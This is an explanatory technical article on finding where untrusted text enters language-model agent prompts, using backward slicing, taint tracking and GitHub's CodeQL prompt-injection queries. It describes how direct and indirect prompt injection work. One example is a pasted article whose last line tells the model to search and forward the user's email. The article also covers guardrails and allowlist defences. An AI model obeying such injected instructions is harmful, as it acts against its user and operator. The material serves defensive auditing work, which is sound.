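# Tracing Untrusted Inputs into LLM Prompts: Backward Slicing, Taint Tracking and the Limits of Code-Level Dependence

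## How untrusted text enters an agent's prompt

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and sends back the result so that the model can generate the next step. Everything the model receives in one call is its prompt. The program assembles the prompt at run time from many pieces, and people outside the developer's control can write some of them, such as a customer's message, a stranger's email or a shop's web page. Security engineers call such data untrusted input. If it contains text that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it against the intent of the user or the company that runs the agent, which is called prompt injection.

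To find where a program is exposed, a developer can start by analyzing its code with two techniques that are much older than language models. Backward slicing starts at a chosen point in the program, here the model call, and works back to collect the statements that may affect it. Taint tracking starts where outside data enters, marks that data as suspect, and follows the mark forward as the program copies and combines values. Both techniques list the inputs that can reach the model call, but they do not show what the model does with those inputs.

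### One turn of the agent loop

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output, for instance by calling a function the model has selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. These functions are called tools, and typical ones run a web search or look up an order. The program describes its tools in the prompt. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, the model requests a tool in a structured format, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it, not the model.

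Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant where a parcel is. The program assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the list of tools and the customer's question, and sends it to the model. The model outputs the name of the order-lookup tool and an order number. The program runs the lookup, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then outputs either another tool request or the reply to the customer. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documents the same cycle for one agent framework, a library that connects a model to prompts, tools, memory and other agents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two optional steps before the tool request: the program may fetch documents from a database, and the model may write out reasoning about what to do next.

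In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the program's second call sends the model the tool definitions, the original question, the model's own tool request and the tool's output. The prompt therefore grows as the agent works, and a web page that entered in the second call will usually still be in the tenth unless the program has cut it. Because the model picks tools while the program is running, the code shows which tools exist but not which of them will supply text in a given run.

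### Who can write to the prompt

Apart from the developer's own instructions, most prompt text comes from one of seven places.

| Origin | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| User message | The person using the product, and anyone whose text that person pastes in |
| Web page | The site's owner, and visitors where the page shows comments or reviews |
| Email | Anyone who has the address |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection that the program searches |
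| Stored memory | The program itself, often by saving text from an earlier conversation |
| Tool description | The tool's developer, who may work for another company |
| Tool result | The tool's operator, and anyone who can write to the data it returns |

How much to trust each of these inputs depends on the product. Wang and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's message as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as partly trusted. That classification suits a personal assistant whose user is also its owner, but it is a poor fit for a public customer-service bot, since anyone can type into one and NIST counts the product's main user among the possible attackers. Program analysis cannot determine which inputs are untrusted, so somebody has to decide that before the analysis starts.

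Stored memory is probably the easiest source to misjudge, because the program wrote it and it looks like the developer's own data. But if an earlier prompt contained a hostile web page, a summary the model saved from that conversation may still carry the page's wording. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation, but the model reads them along with everything else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which plugin documentation biased a model's choices and attackers poisoned stored memory. It also distinguishes permission to publish content that an agent will read from authority to direct the agent, a distinction that is lost when a prompt combines text from different sources. For example, a seller may describe a product on its own page but has no authority over what the buyer's assistant does.

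### System text and user text

Chat models receive the prompt as a list of messages, each with a role. System text, or the system prompt, contains the developer's standing instructions, such as NIST's example telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. User text contains the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI and calls messages from the application's developer "developer" messages.

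The roles rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this ranking determines which instruction the model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Tool output has no authority by default, but a higher-ranking instruction can give it some, as when a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature and expects it to respect the project's configuration files.

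A message's role shows only where the program put the text, not who wrote it. The *Model Spec* describes the user role as covering end users' input and also as "a catch-all for data" that the model should have, and developers may send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the Claude interface has no separate role for tools and places their results inside user messages. A web page can therefore arrive in a message marked "user" although the user has never seen it. Untrusted text can also enter system prompts, because developers often write them as templates with placeholders that the program fills at run time. Whatever fills a placeholder gets the same authority as the developer's own text.

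The model also has to learn the ranking, and nothing in the program enforces it. NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Database programmers can avoid that attack by sending the command and the values separately, but a model receives instructions and data as one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also text in that sequence, and the model has to interpret them. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

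### Direct and indirect prompt injection

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the product's user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection comes from a third party who never interacts with the model directly, and NIST notes that the victim is often the user.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, the third party only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record.

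The survey (2026) stresses that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the agent fetches the attacker's content for a legitimate reason and adds it to the trusted text in the prompt, where the model may take the attacker's instructions as part of its task. Developers cannot simply keep such content out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines web agents by their use of the web to carry out tasks, so these agents cannot do their work without reading untrusted text.

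Some cases fall between the two. In one *Model Spec* example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing that the last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward the results. A third party wrote the instruction, but the user put it in the prompt. In the code, the pasted article and an ordinary question arrive through the same variable. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers prompts that fail to separate outside data from the developer's directives, but notes that indirect injection may have a different root cause.

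### A small program to trace

The Python program below is an invented example of a shop assistant, reduced to a single model call. A full agent would run the last line in a loop.

```
 1  def answer(request, account):
 2      message = request.form["message"]
 3      page = fetch(COURIER_URL)
 4      note = read_note(account.id)
 5      if account.tier == "premium":
 6          system = PREMIUM_PROMPT
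 7      else:
 8          system = BASIC_PROMPT
 9      locale = request.headers["Accept-Language"]
10      log.info("message length: %d", len(message))
11      user = f"Locale: {locale}\nNote: {note}\nPage: {page}\nCustomer: {message}"
12      return call_model(system, user)
```

The names in capitals stand for fixed text that the developer wrote. Line 3 fetches a courier's public page about delivery delays. Line 4 reads a note that another part of the shop's software saved after the customer's last conversation. Line 9 reads the language setting that the customer's browser sends, which the customer can replace with any text. Line 11 fills the four placeholders of a template.

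A source is a point where untrusted input enters the program. Line 2 is a source for the message, line 3 for the page and line 9 for the locale. Line 4 may also be a source, depending on who wrote the words in the note, which these twelve lines do not show. A sink is a point where it matters whether untrusted data arrives. Here the sinks are the two arguments of the model call in line 12.

A barrier, also called a sanitizer, is a check or transformation at which an analysis stops following the data. This program has none. If line 9 accepted only codes from a list of twenty languages, that check would be a sensible barrier, because the customer could still pick a language but not write a sentence. An equally good check for the message is hard to think of, because the message has to be free text to be useful.

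One statement has a data dependence on another when it uses a value that the other computed. Line 11 uses `page`, which line 3 computed, so line 11 has a data dependence on line 3. A statement has a control dependence on a test that determines whether it runs. Lines 6 and 8 both have a control dependence on line 5, whose test determines which of them runs. The program never copies the account tier into the prompt, yet a change of tier replaces the model's standing instructions. Line 10 uses the message, but nothing that goes into the prompt uses anything line 10 produces.

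Anyone who audits this program has to find out which inputs can reach the prompt and which of those change what the model does. An input has reach if some path can carry it into the prompt, whatever the model then does with it. It has influence if changing it would change the model's output or action. When the customer asks how to return a pair of shoes, the courier's page is in the prompt, but the reply might be word for word the same without it. In another run, one sentence on that page might determine the whole answer.

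*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record and trace what agents do, treats the key question about indirect injection as whether the malicious content affected a later tool call, an argument, a memory update or an external action. Code alone is a poor guide to that, partly because a model can respond differently to the same text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five attack tasks on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25 attempts at each. The agent's code was the same on every attempt, so any analysis of that code would have produced the same list of inputs each time.

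## Backward slicing from the model call

An auditor can work back from the model call and ignore code that could not have affected it. Programmers usually trace a wrong output value in the same way, and program slicing began as a debugging aid. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, tested whether experienced programmers do this without being told to. Weiser gave 21 of them three programs to debug, the longest 150 lines, and afterwards showed them code fragments with the variable names changed. They recognised the scattered statements that bore on the bug in almost half of the 63 cases, not significantly less often than they recognised blocks of adjacent lines.

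### What a slice preserves

A backward slice starts from a slicing criterion, which pairs a statement with a set of variables. Weiser describes it as a window for observing the values of those variables just before the statement runs. For the shop assistant, the natural criterion is line 12 with the variables `system` and `user`. If the statement runs several times, as the model call in an agent loop does, the window shows a sequence of values.

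A slice is a smaller program that looks the same through the window. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, a journal article with the same title, makes this exact. Record a run of program P as a trajectory T, a list of pairs (n, s) in which n is the statement about to run and s holds the value of every variable at that moment. For a criterion (i, V), the projection of T throws away every pair except those at statement i, and every value except those of the variables in V. A slice is any program that satisfies two conditions:

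1. Deleting zero or more statements from P produces it.
2. On every input on which P halts, it also halts, and its projected trajectory equals P's.

If slicing deletes statement i, the comparison uses the nearest later statement that remains. The second condition covers only runs that halt, because no algorithm can find slices that must also match the original program on runs that never end, as Weiser pointed out in 1981.

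Every program is a slice of itself, so the aim is to delete as much as possible. No algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program, and Weiser's proof of this also applies to the shop assistant. Suppose the developer adds a long calculation to the premium branch, just before line 6, and the calculation touches none of the variables that go into the prompt. If it always finishes, premium customers get their own standing instructions and the slice must include line 6. If it never finishes, no premium run halts, so the second condition doesn't apply to those runs and line 6 can be deleted. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore determine whether an arbitrary calculation finishes, which is the halting problem and can't be solved by any algorithm for all programs.

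### The algorithm

Practical slicers compute an approximate slice that may be too large. Weiser's method needs only the set of variables each statement uses and the set it changes.

1. Mark the variables in the criterion as relevant.
2. Step backwards through the program. If a statement changes a relevant variable, add the statement to the slice, remove that variable from the relevant set, and put in the variables that the statement used. If it changes none, leave the set as it is. Where two paths lead forward from a statement, combine the sets from both.
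3. Find every branch that can decide whether a statement in the slice runs. Add it, and repeat step 2 from that branch with the variables in its test.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

The process must end because the slice only grows and the program has a finite number of statements. Weiser gives a worst-case time of O(*n e* log *e*) for *n* statements and *e* possible steps from one statement to the next, and reports that real slices took much less time.

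To find the branches in step 3, the algorithm looks for the point where all paths out of a branch meet again. Any statement between the branch and that point may run or not, depending on the test. In the shop assistant, the two paths out of line 5 meet at line 9, and lines 6 and 8 lie between lines 5 and 9.

The algorithm ignores what a statement computes. If line 11 used `page[:0]`, which is always an empty string, none of the courier's page could enter the prompt, but line 3 would stay in the slice because line 11 would still use `page`. This is over-approximation, which means including everything that might happen and, as a result, some things that cannot. For an audit, this is usually the better way to err, because a person can remove a harmless input from a list but is unlikely to think of one that the list omits.

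### Slicing the shop assistant by hand

The table below follows step 2 from the prompt arguments up to the top of the function. It leaves out the fixed text in capitals and treats `request` and `account` as single variables.

| Line | What the algorithm does | Relevant variables before the line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Starts here | `system`, `user` |
| 11 | Keeps it: changes `user` | `system`, `locale`, `note`, `page`, `message` |
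| 10 | Skips it: changes none of these | no change |
| 9 | Keeps it: changes `locale` | `system`, `request`, `note`, `page`, `message` |
| 6 and 8 | Keeps both: each changes `system` | `request`, `note`, `page`, `message` |
| 5 | Skips it in this round | no change |
| 4 | Keeps it: changes `note` | `request`, `account`, `page`, `message` |
| 3 | Keeps it: changes `page` | `request`, `account`, `message` |
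| 2 | Keeps it: changes `message` | `request`, `account` |

The second round adds line 5, whose test decides whether line 6 or line 8 runs. The test uses `account.tier`, so the algorithm traces it back to `account`, which was already in the set. No other branch controls anything in the slice, so the algorithm stops.

The slice leaves out only line 10, the log line. It keeps the account tier because of the control dependence. A search for variables that appear in the template would have missed the tier.

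Slicing deletes only one of the function's twelve lines because the function is short and almost all of it builds the prompt. Similarly, Weiser found in 1981 that almost every slice of a 15-line matrix multiplication routine contained the whole routine. In the largest program he tested, which had 380 lines, three slices averaged 100 lines. An agent program that also handles billing, logging and page layout should shrink more than the shop assistant does, though how much depends on how interdependent its code is.

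Even line 10 is left out of the slice only because this example ignores exceptions. If writing to the log can fail and stop the function, then line 12 runs only when line 10 succeeds, which makes line 12 control dependent on line 10. *Thin Slicing* (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, 2007) describes this problem in Java, where many later statements can depend on whether an earlier one throws an exception. A slicer that models every possible failure will therefore keep a lot of code that doesn't affect the wording of a prompt.

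### Slicing as a walk through a graph

Weiser's method recomputes its sets of variables for every criterion. It is quicker to compute all the dependences once, store them as a graph and traverse it for each criterion. *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* (Ottenstein and Ottenstein, 1984) proposed slicing this way. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) explained in full how to build the graph, mainly for compilers that rearrange code to make it run faster.

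Each node in a program dependence graph is a statement or a test. For slicing, an edge runs to each statement from every statement or test it depends on for data or control. For a data edge, the first statement must set a variable that the second uses, and there must be a path from the first to the second that doesn't overwrite it. Ferrante and colleagues draw a control edge from test X to statement Y only if one branch of X always leads to Y and the other may avoid it. Line 11 runs whichever way the test on line 5 goes, so it has no control edge from line 5.

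Slicing now means collecting every node that has a path of data and control edges to the criterion. The procedure starts with a list containing only the model call. It takes a node off the list, marks it, adds every unmarked node with an edge into that node, and repeats until the list is empty. From line 12 it reaches lines 11, 6 and 8 in one step, then 2, 3, 4, 9 and 5. Line 10 has an edge from line 2 but no outgoing edges, so the walk never reaches it. The running time is proportional to the size of the part of the graph that the walk covers.

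The result depends on which dependences the graph contains. Ottenstein and Ottenstein describe a program that reads a value from a file, reads and discards the next one, and repeats. The discarded value never enters a calculation, and Weiser's slices could omit the statement that reads it. But each read moves the position in the file, so without that statement the next read would return something different. Ottenstein and Ottenstein therefore treat the file as a variable that every read changes. An agent that takes messages from a queue poses the same problem, because the code that discards one message determines which message the model receives next.

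### Why calls and returns must match

In a program with many functions, a slicer has to follow values into a function and back out. When the slice reaches a call, Weiser's method adds a new criterion at the end of the called function. When the slice reaches the start of a function, the method adds one at every call to that function. *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) showed that this includes code that cannot affect the original criterion.

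Suppose the shop's developer writes a helper, `trim(text)`, that shortens long text. Line 2 now applies it to the customer's message, and line 10 applies it to the customer's postal address before writing the address to the log. Working back from the prompt, Weiser's method enters `trim` from line 2, traces the result to the parameter `text`, and then continues to every caller, including line 10. The slice therefore includes the address as a possible source of the prompt's text. No run of the program could put the address in the prompt, because a call from line 10 returns to line 10.

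The example in Horwitz and colleagues' paper is a small program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10. It uses one procedure, Add, both to update the running total and to increase the counter. Slicing on the counter with Weiser's method returns the whole program, while a correct slice leaves out everything to do with the total.

Their solution has three parts.

- The graph gets extra nodes at every call, one for each value that goes in and one for each value that comes out.
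- Before any slicing, an analysis works out which inputs of each call can affect which outputs and adds a direct edge between them. With these shortcuts a walk can cross a call without entering the function.
- The slicer then makes two passes. The first goes from the criterion up into callers and crosses other calls by the shortcuts. The second starts from everything the first has marked and goes down into the called functions, but never back up.

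In the shop's case, the first pass crosses the call to `trim` in line 2 and reaches the message. The second pass enters the body of `trim` to collect its statements but cannot leave through line 10, so the slice excludes the address.

The benefit of matching calls and returns depends on what the slice is for. On one bug in a small Java program, Sridharan and colleagues found that matching cut the full slice from 8,067 statements to 381. For a programmer who inspected statements in order of distance from the failure and stopped at the bug, it cut the number inspected only from 32 to 26. An audit of prompt inputs needs the complete list, so the reduction in the full slice is the relevant one. On their larger programs, however, matching made the graph grow past ten million nodes and exhaust the gigabyte of memory available, so they compared the two kinds of slice without it.

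### Code that the slicer cannot read

Programs also call functions whose code the slicer does not have. Weiser assumes the worst case, that such a function reads and changes everything it could access. Horwitz and colleagues make the equivalent assumption in the graph by connecting every input of the call to every output. They add that a person can replace these connections with a precise description of a library function whose code is missing. Such a description is a flow summary, a rule specifying which inputs of a call can affect its outputs.

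In the shop assistant, `log.info` is a call of this kind. The slice still omits line 10, because the logger receives only a number and cannot change the text in `message`. But agents usually keep the conversation in a list, and a Python function can modify a list passed to it. If line 10 logged the whole conversation, a slicer without a flow summary for `log.info` would have to keep the line because the call might modify the messages.

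The model call is the extreme case because no code shows which parts of a prompt affect which parts of the output, so the slicer has to treat every part as affecting all of it. This causes no difficulty within a single turn, where the slicing criterion lies just before the call. In a loop, however, each prompt also depends on the model's earlier outputs. A slice from the tenth call therefore contains every input to the previous nine, including a web page that the program has since cut from the conversation. The slice correctly includes whatever might matter, but it does little to help an auditor narrow the list.

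### Static, dynamic and thin slices

The slices so far are static, meaning they cover every run that the code seems to allow. A dynamic slice covers one run and contains only the statements that the value depended on in that run. Weiser briefly mentioned the idea in 1981, when he noted that some debuggers could trace references to a variable back a little way and called the result a kind of "dynamic slice".

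For a customer with a basic account, a dynamic slice of the shop assistant drops line 6, which did not run, and keeps lines 5 and 8. A dynamic slice can drop much more of a large program, where most of the code is idle in any given run. But other runs may use inputs that the sliced run did not. If line 3 fetched the courier's page only when a parcel was late, the dynamic slice of an on-time delivery would omit the page, and an auditor who relied on it would miss the input that a stranger can most easily write to.

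Thin slicing also covers all runs, but it keeps fewer kinds of dependence. Sridharan and colleagues divide a full slice into producers, which compute a value or copy it to the point of interest, and explainers, which show why the producers have that effect. A thin slice contains only the producers, so it leaves out control dependences and statements that merely determine which object in memory the program reads or writes. In their main example, a program stores people's first names in a list and later prints them, but "John" comes out as "Joh". The full slice contains all the code shown, while the thin slice has six statements, which trace the name back through the list to the line that drops its last letter.

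In the shop assistant, a thin slice from line 12 keeps the lines that supply the text and drops the test in line 5. Whether it keeps `account.id` in line 4 depends on the code of `read_note`. If the function uses the identifier only as an index into a table of notes, the slice leaves it out because it contributes no words to the note.

| Slice from line 12 | Lines it drops | What it can cost an auditor |
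|---|---|---|
| Static | 10 | Time spent on inputs that no real run would use |
| Dynamic, basic account | 6 and 10 | Inputs that enter only in other runs |
| Thin | 5 and 10 | Inputs that choose text without supplying any |

In debugging tasks, simulated users inspected 3.3 times fewer statements with thin slices than with full slices before finding what they needed. In program-understanding tasks, they inspected 9.4 times fewer. Sridharan and colleagues decided beforehand which control dependences were relevant and counted only those for both methods, so the gain comes from data dependences alone. They also found that the relevant conditional tests were nearly always close to a statement in the thin slice, where a programmer would see them anyway. That holds for line 5, which is directly above the text it selects, but it may not hold in an agent program that chooses its system prompt in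 one file and calls the model in another.

A thin slice is a good first way to find whose words are in the prompt, but it is too small to show who can change the prompt. Sridharan and colleagues let the user expand a thin slice step by step, taking further thin slices from a test or from the statements that explain a memory access. Expanding it fully produces the full slice, so an auditor could start with the producers and then add the tests that select between prompts.

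### From the edge of the slice to a list of sources

The walk back from the criterion has to end somewhere. In Ottenstein and Ottenstein's description it ends at inputs, at constants, or at nodes it has already visited. The inputs and constants form the edge of the slice, and for an audit they are the most useful part of it. For the shop assistant, the inputs are:

- the message field of the customer's form
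- the language setting in the request's headers
- the page that `fetch` returns
- the note that `read_note` returns
- the account's tier
- the account's identifier

The constants are the two sets of standing instructions, the courier's web address, the word "premium" in the test, and the template's fixed words.

The list is this detailed only if the slicer tracks the parts of an object separately. The hand-worked table treated `request` as a single variable, so the message and the language setting would have merged into one entry. Ferrante and colleagues describe a similar simplification for arrays, where a compiler treats a change to one element as a change to the whole array. This is safe, but if an agent keeps every message in one list, it would reduce the entire conversation to one entry.

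Each input on the list is a candidate source, but whether it is an actual one depends on facts outside the graph. The edge from line 3 to the template looks the same as the edge from line 4, although a courier company wrote one text and the shop's own software saved the other. Constants need checking too, because a developer might later load the standing instructions from a shared document that half the company can edit, without changing the rest of the slice.

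The graph does help with a second judgement, which is how much of the prompt an outsider could write through a given input. The account tier is arguably under the customer's control, since anyone can pay for a premium account. But it reaches the prompt only through a control edge, so it can only select one of two texts that the developer wrote. The language setting reaches the template through data edges, so whole sentences can get through, even though it looks more harmless than the tier. An auditor should probably look at the header first.

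Horwitz and colleagues define a forward slice as everything that a given value might affect, and compute it by following the same graph's edges forwards. The forward slice from the courier's page in line 3 contains only lines 11 and 12. Taint tracking also runs forwards, but leaves out most of what a full slice would keep.

The stored note is the hardest entry to judge from this list. The slice stops at `read_note`, so the auditor has to find the statement that saves the note and take a second slice from there to learn whose words it contains. If that statement saves a model-written summary, the second slice leads back to another prompt, which has its own inputs to check.

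## Taint queries that look for untrusted input in prompts

A slice from the model call lists everything that may affect the prompt, and an auditor then has to work out which entries an outsider can write. In taint analysis, someone first decides which program points are sources, and the tool reports only the sources whose data can reach a sink. The result is shorter than a slice. Since July 2026, GitHub has included a check of this kind for JavaScript prompts in its ordinary code scanning.

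### How taint spreads

Taint analysis also treats the program as a graph, but each node is now a value at one point in the program, such as `message` in line 2 of the shop assistant. An edge runs from one value to another if the first can pass into the second. The analyst supplies a set of sources *S*, a set of sinks *K* and a set of barriers *B*. The tool reports a source *s* from *S* together with a sink *k* from *K* if the graph contains a path

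*s* = *n*₀ → *n*₁ → … → *n*ₘ = *k*

on which no node belongs to *B*. This is forward reachability. A tool may also search backwards from the sinks, and it will find the same pairs. The larger difference from slicing is in the edges, which come from propagation rules like these:

| Operation on a tainted value `b` | Does the result carry taint? |
|---|---|
| `a = b` | Yes, the value is the same |
| Storing `b` in a field and reading that field | Yes, the value is the same |
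| `"Page: " + b`, or a template with `b` in a placeholder | Yes, the result contains the text |
| `b.strip()` or `b[:500]` | Yes, some or all of the text survives |
| `len(b)` | Usually not, since the result is only a number |
| `table[b]` | Usually not, since `b` only selects an entry |
| A call to a library whose code is missing | Usually only if a flow summary allows it |

A careful slicer would do the opposite of the last row and assume that data passes through any function it cannot read. Most taint tools assume that nothing passes through, because otherwise they would produce more alerts than anyone could read. If a function's summary is missing, the tool therefore misses any real flow through that function and gives the developer no sign that anything is missing.

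Suppose an auditor of the shop assistant marks the message, the courier's page, the stored note and the locale as sources. Lines 2, 3, 4 and 9 taint four variables. Line 10 passes only a length to the logger, which is not a prompt. Line 11 copies all four texts into the template, so `user` carries taint from each of them. At line 12, the tool finds a path from every source to the `user` argument and none to the `system` argument.

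The account tier, which the backward slice kept, is missing from the taint query's results. Line 6 assigns fixed text, so no value passes from `account.tier` into `system`. Marking the whole `account` object as a source would not change the result for the `system` argument, because the connection is a control dependence, which most taint queries do not follow.

These queries leave out control dependence because following it would make them report almost every prompt. Nearly every web program tests its input somewhere. If the shop assistant, for example, checked that the message wasn't empty before it did anything else, every later line would depend on the message, including the lines that choose the developer's own fixed text.

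In principle, a taint query that ignores control dependence can miss whole sentences of untrusted text. A program could compare each character of a message with every letter of the alphabet and append a matching constant each time, which would copy the message without any data dependence on it. Hardly anyone builds a prompt that way by accident. But programs often use an `if` to choose between two system prompts, so an auditor who needs to know who can switch the instructions should still compute a backward slice that includes control dependence.

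### Code as a database

CodeQL is the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning. It first converts a program into a relational database that holds the syntax tree, the control-flow and data-flow graphs, and type information (Trent, 2026, *Must Learn CodeQL*). A security check is a query against that database, written in a language called QL. The simplified outline below shows the main parts of a taint query. `SystemPrompt` and `AllowlistCheck` are invented names.

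```
module PromptConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n)  { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n)    { n instanceof SystemPrompt }
  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof AllowlistCheck }
}
module PromptFlow = TaintTracking::Global<PromptConfig>;
```

Each of the three predicates is a condition on nodes, and the nodes that meet it form one of the sets *S*, *K* and *B*. `RemoteFlowSource` is CodeQL's built-in collection of places where data arrives over the network, such as the parameters of a web request.

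The last line determines which kinds of step the query follows. CodeQL distinguishes value-preserving steps, such as an assignment, from taint steps, which make a new value partly from the old one. With `DataFlow::Global` in place of `TaintTracking::Global`, the query would follow only value-preserving steps. It would find a program that uses a customer's text as the entire system prompt, but miss one that puts a few words in front of that text. Since programs usually build prompts by joining strings, a prompt query needs the taint steps.

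A query can only be as complete as its models of libraries, which describe the calls that matter. According to GitHub's release note, CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) added both sources and sinks to these models. The new sources are the parameters of page handlers in Razor Pages, a way of building web pages in C#, and existing queries for SQL injection can now find flaws that start there. The new sinks are prompts for OpenAI's video generator Sora, instructions for OpenAI's real-time sessions, prompts for an older Anthropic interface, and cached content and system instructions in Google's library. JavaScript programs that used the calls behind these sinks were just as exposed before the release, but the earlier models did not cover those calls.

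Most of the sink models are short entries in data files that name a function and one of its arguments. That format cannot describe a chat message, whose `content` field is a system prompt if the `role` field contains "system" and a user prompt if it contains "user". The developers therefore wrote those cases in QL, which can look at both fields. BazookaMusic (2026) explains this in the CodeQL pull request *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*.

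The models can also be wrong. *Prompt injection detection for python* (BazookaMusic, 2026), a second pull request, extended the JavaScript work to Python. A later check against the libraries' source code found that its model for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, listed a method that the official Python library does not have. The tests called the same non-existent method, so they could not have revealed the mistake. The query would have missed calls to the correct method in real programs.

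### GitHub's prompt-injection queries

In February 2026, GitHub announced its first query of this kind, the experimental `py/prompt-injection`, in *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). It checked Python programs that use language models. This single query covered all prompts and was not included in the standard sets of checks.

The JavaScript work of June 2026 split the problem between two new queries, according to which part of the prompt the data enters. Both belong to CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection. MITRE links that entry to command injection, in which outside text changes a command that a program runs. According to MITRE, developers can introduce the weakness in the design, by giving the model trusted and untrusted text without distinguishing them, or in the implementation, by failing to validate a particular input. A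 taint query is much better suited to finding implementation mistakes, because it can point to the line where the input enters.

The table shows where the two queries look, with a few entries from the Python version, which follows the same scheme.

| Where the data arrives | Query |
|---|---|
| A message with the role "system" or "developer" | System prompt |
| The `system` field of an Anthropic call | System prompt |
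| An agent's instructions, or the description of a tool | System prompt |
| A message with the role "assistant" | System prompt |
| A message with the role "user" | User prompt |
| The input that starts an agent's run | User prompt |
| A prompt for an image or a video | User prompt |

The "assistant" row covers messages that the program writes and labels as the model's. A customer has no legitimate reason to supply text that the model will treat as its own output.

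GitHub's documentation page *System prompt injection* rates the first query's security severity at 7.8 out of 10 and its precision as high. The query is in the default code-scanning suite, so it runs unless a developer chooses otherwise. BazookaMusic first put the user-prompt query in the experimental folder, expecting many false positives, then moved it to the stable queries with its precision set to low. That label excludes it from all the standard suites, so a developer has to select it specifically.

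The difference reflects what each part of a prompt is for. Customers' words belong in a user message, so an alert about every such message would only flag a chatbot's intended behavior. BazookaMusic recommends the user-prompt query mainly for seeing all the flows into a prompt, since developers often overlook some. The user-prompt query, which is off by default, is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants a complete list of inputs.

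The July release made `js/system-prompt-injection` available, and GitHub's announcement names only that query. A proposal to replace the experimental Python query with the same pair was ready for review on 3 July, but in late August GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python*, an index of the queries in the latest release, still listed only `py/prompt-injection` under CWE-1427.

### One persona, two repairs

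GitHub's documentation illustrates the system query with a small web service in which the visitor picks a persona for the assistant. The program reads the persona from the web address, appends it to the words "You are a helpful assistant. Act as a", and sends the result as the system message. It sends the visitor's question in a separate user message. CodeQL reports a path from the persona parameter, through the string concatenation, to the system message. It does not report the question, although the visitor also controls that.

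One fix is to accept only listed values, such as "pirate", "teacher" or "poet", and return an error for anything else before calling the model. CodeQL's taint library treats a comparison with fixed values as a barrier by default, so the path ends there and the alert disappears.

The prompt still depends on the visitor after this repair. A full slice would keep the persona parameter, because its value determines which of the three words enters the system message. But the visitor can no longer put their own text into it, and the developer can try all three versions of the prompt before releasing the product. This is about as strong as a barrier for prompts can be, and it works whatever the model does.

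The other repair moves the persona into a user message, after the words "Persona to act as". The system message then contains only the developer's instructions to adopt the persona but ignore any other instructions in it. This also clears the system-prompt alert, because the persona no longer enters a system message.

Here the visitor's free text still reaches the model word for word in the same call, but under a different role. GitHub says the model then treats the text as user content and not as a trusted instruction. This assumes the model has been trained to do so reliably, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not always respect the ranking of roles. The persona is also a hard case for that ranking, because the model has to follow part of the text for the persona to work and ignore the rest, and the visitor writes both parts. The repair probably lowers the risk, by an amount that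 depends on the model. The user-prompt query would still report the path.

When a system-prompt alert disappears, an auditor should therefore check which repair the developer used. Both repairs clear the alert, but one removes the visitor's wording from the prompt and the other only relabels it.

GitHub's documentation applies the allowlist to tool descriptions too. In its example, the program inserts a visitor's topic into the description of a research assistant's lookup tool. The repaired description names three fixed topics: science, history and geography. The model now picks the topic when it requests the tool, so the program also restricts the tool's parameter to those three values and checks it again before the lookup. The second check matters because the visitor's question is still in the prompt and could influence the model's choice.

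### Barriers for free text

A barrier in a taint query marks a check that the query's author has decided is good enough. That decision is easy for a fixed list. The user-prompt query required a harder decision about guardrails, which are checks that inspect a prompt for signs of attack before the main model receives it.

BazookaMusic treated calls through OpenAI's guardrails library as safe in the user-prompt query, but conceded that a developer might misconfigure the library or use a guardrail unrelated to the attack. The system-prompt query makes no exception for guardrails, on the grounds that they are not deterministic and that user input does not belong in a system prompt.

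The guardrail in the accompanying JavaScript example is a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. Any text it wrongly passes still reaches the main model, but CodeQL treats the guardrail as a barrier and stops tracking the text there. A developer can therefore clear the alert by switching to the guarded client, even if the customer's question still enters the prompt unchanged. An auditor making an inventory of inputs would do better to remove this barrier from the query and note the guardrail beside the input's entry.

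The Python version of the example shows how few other defences are available. The repaired program checks the requested language against a list of four and tells the model to ignore instructions inside the question. It uses no guardrail, and the question passes from the web request into the user message as before. Under the query's rules, the program should still raise an alert. That result is fair, because a program meant to answer free-text questions has to accept free text.

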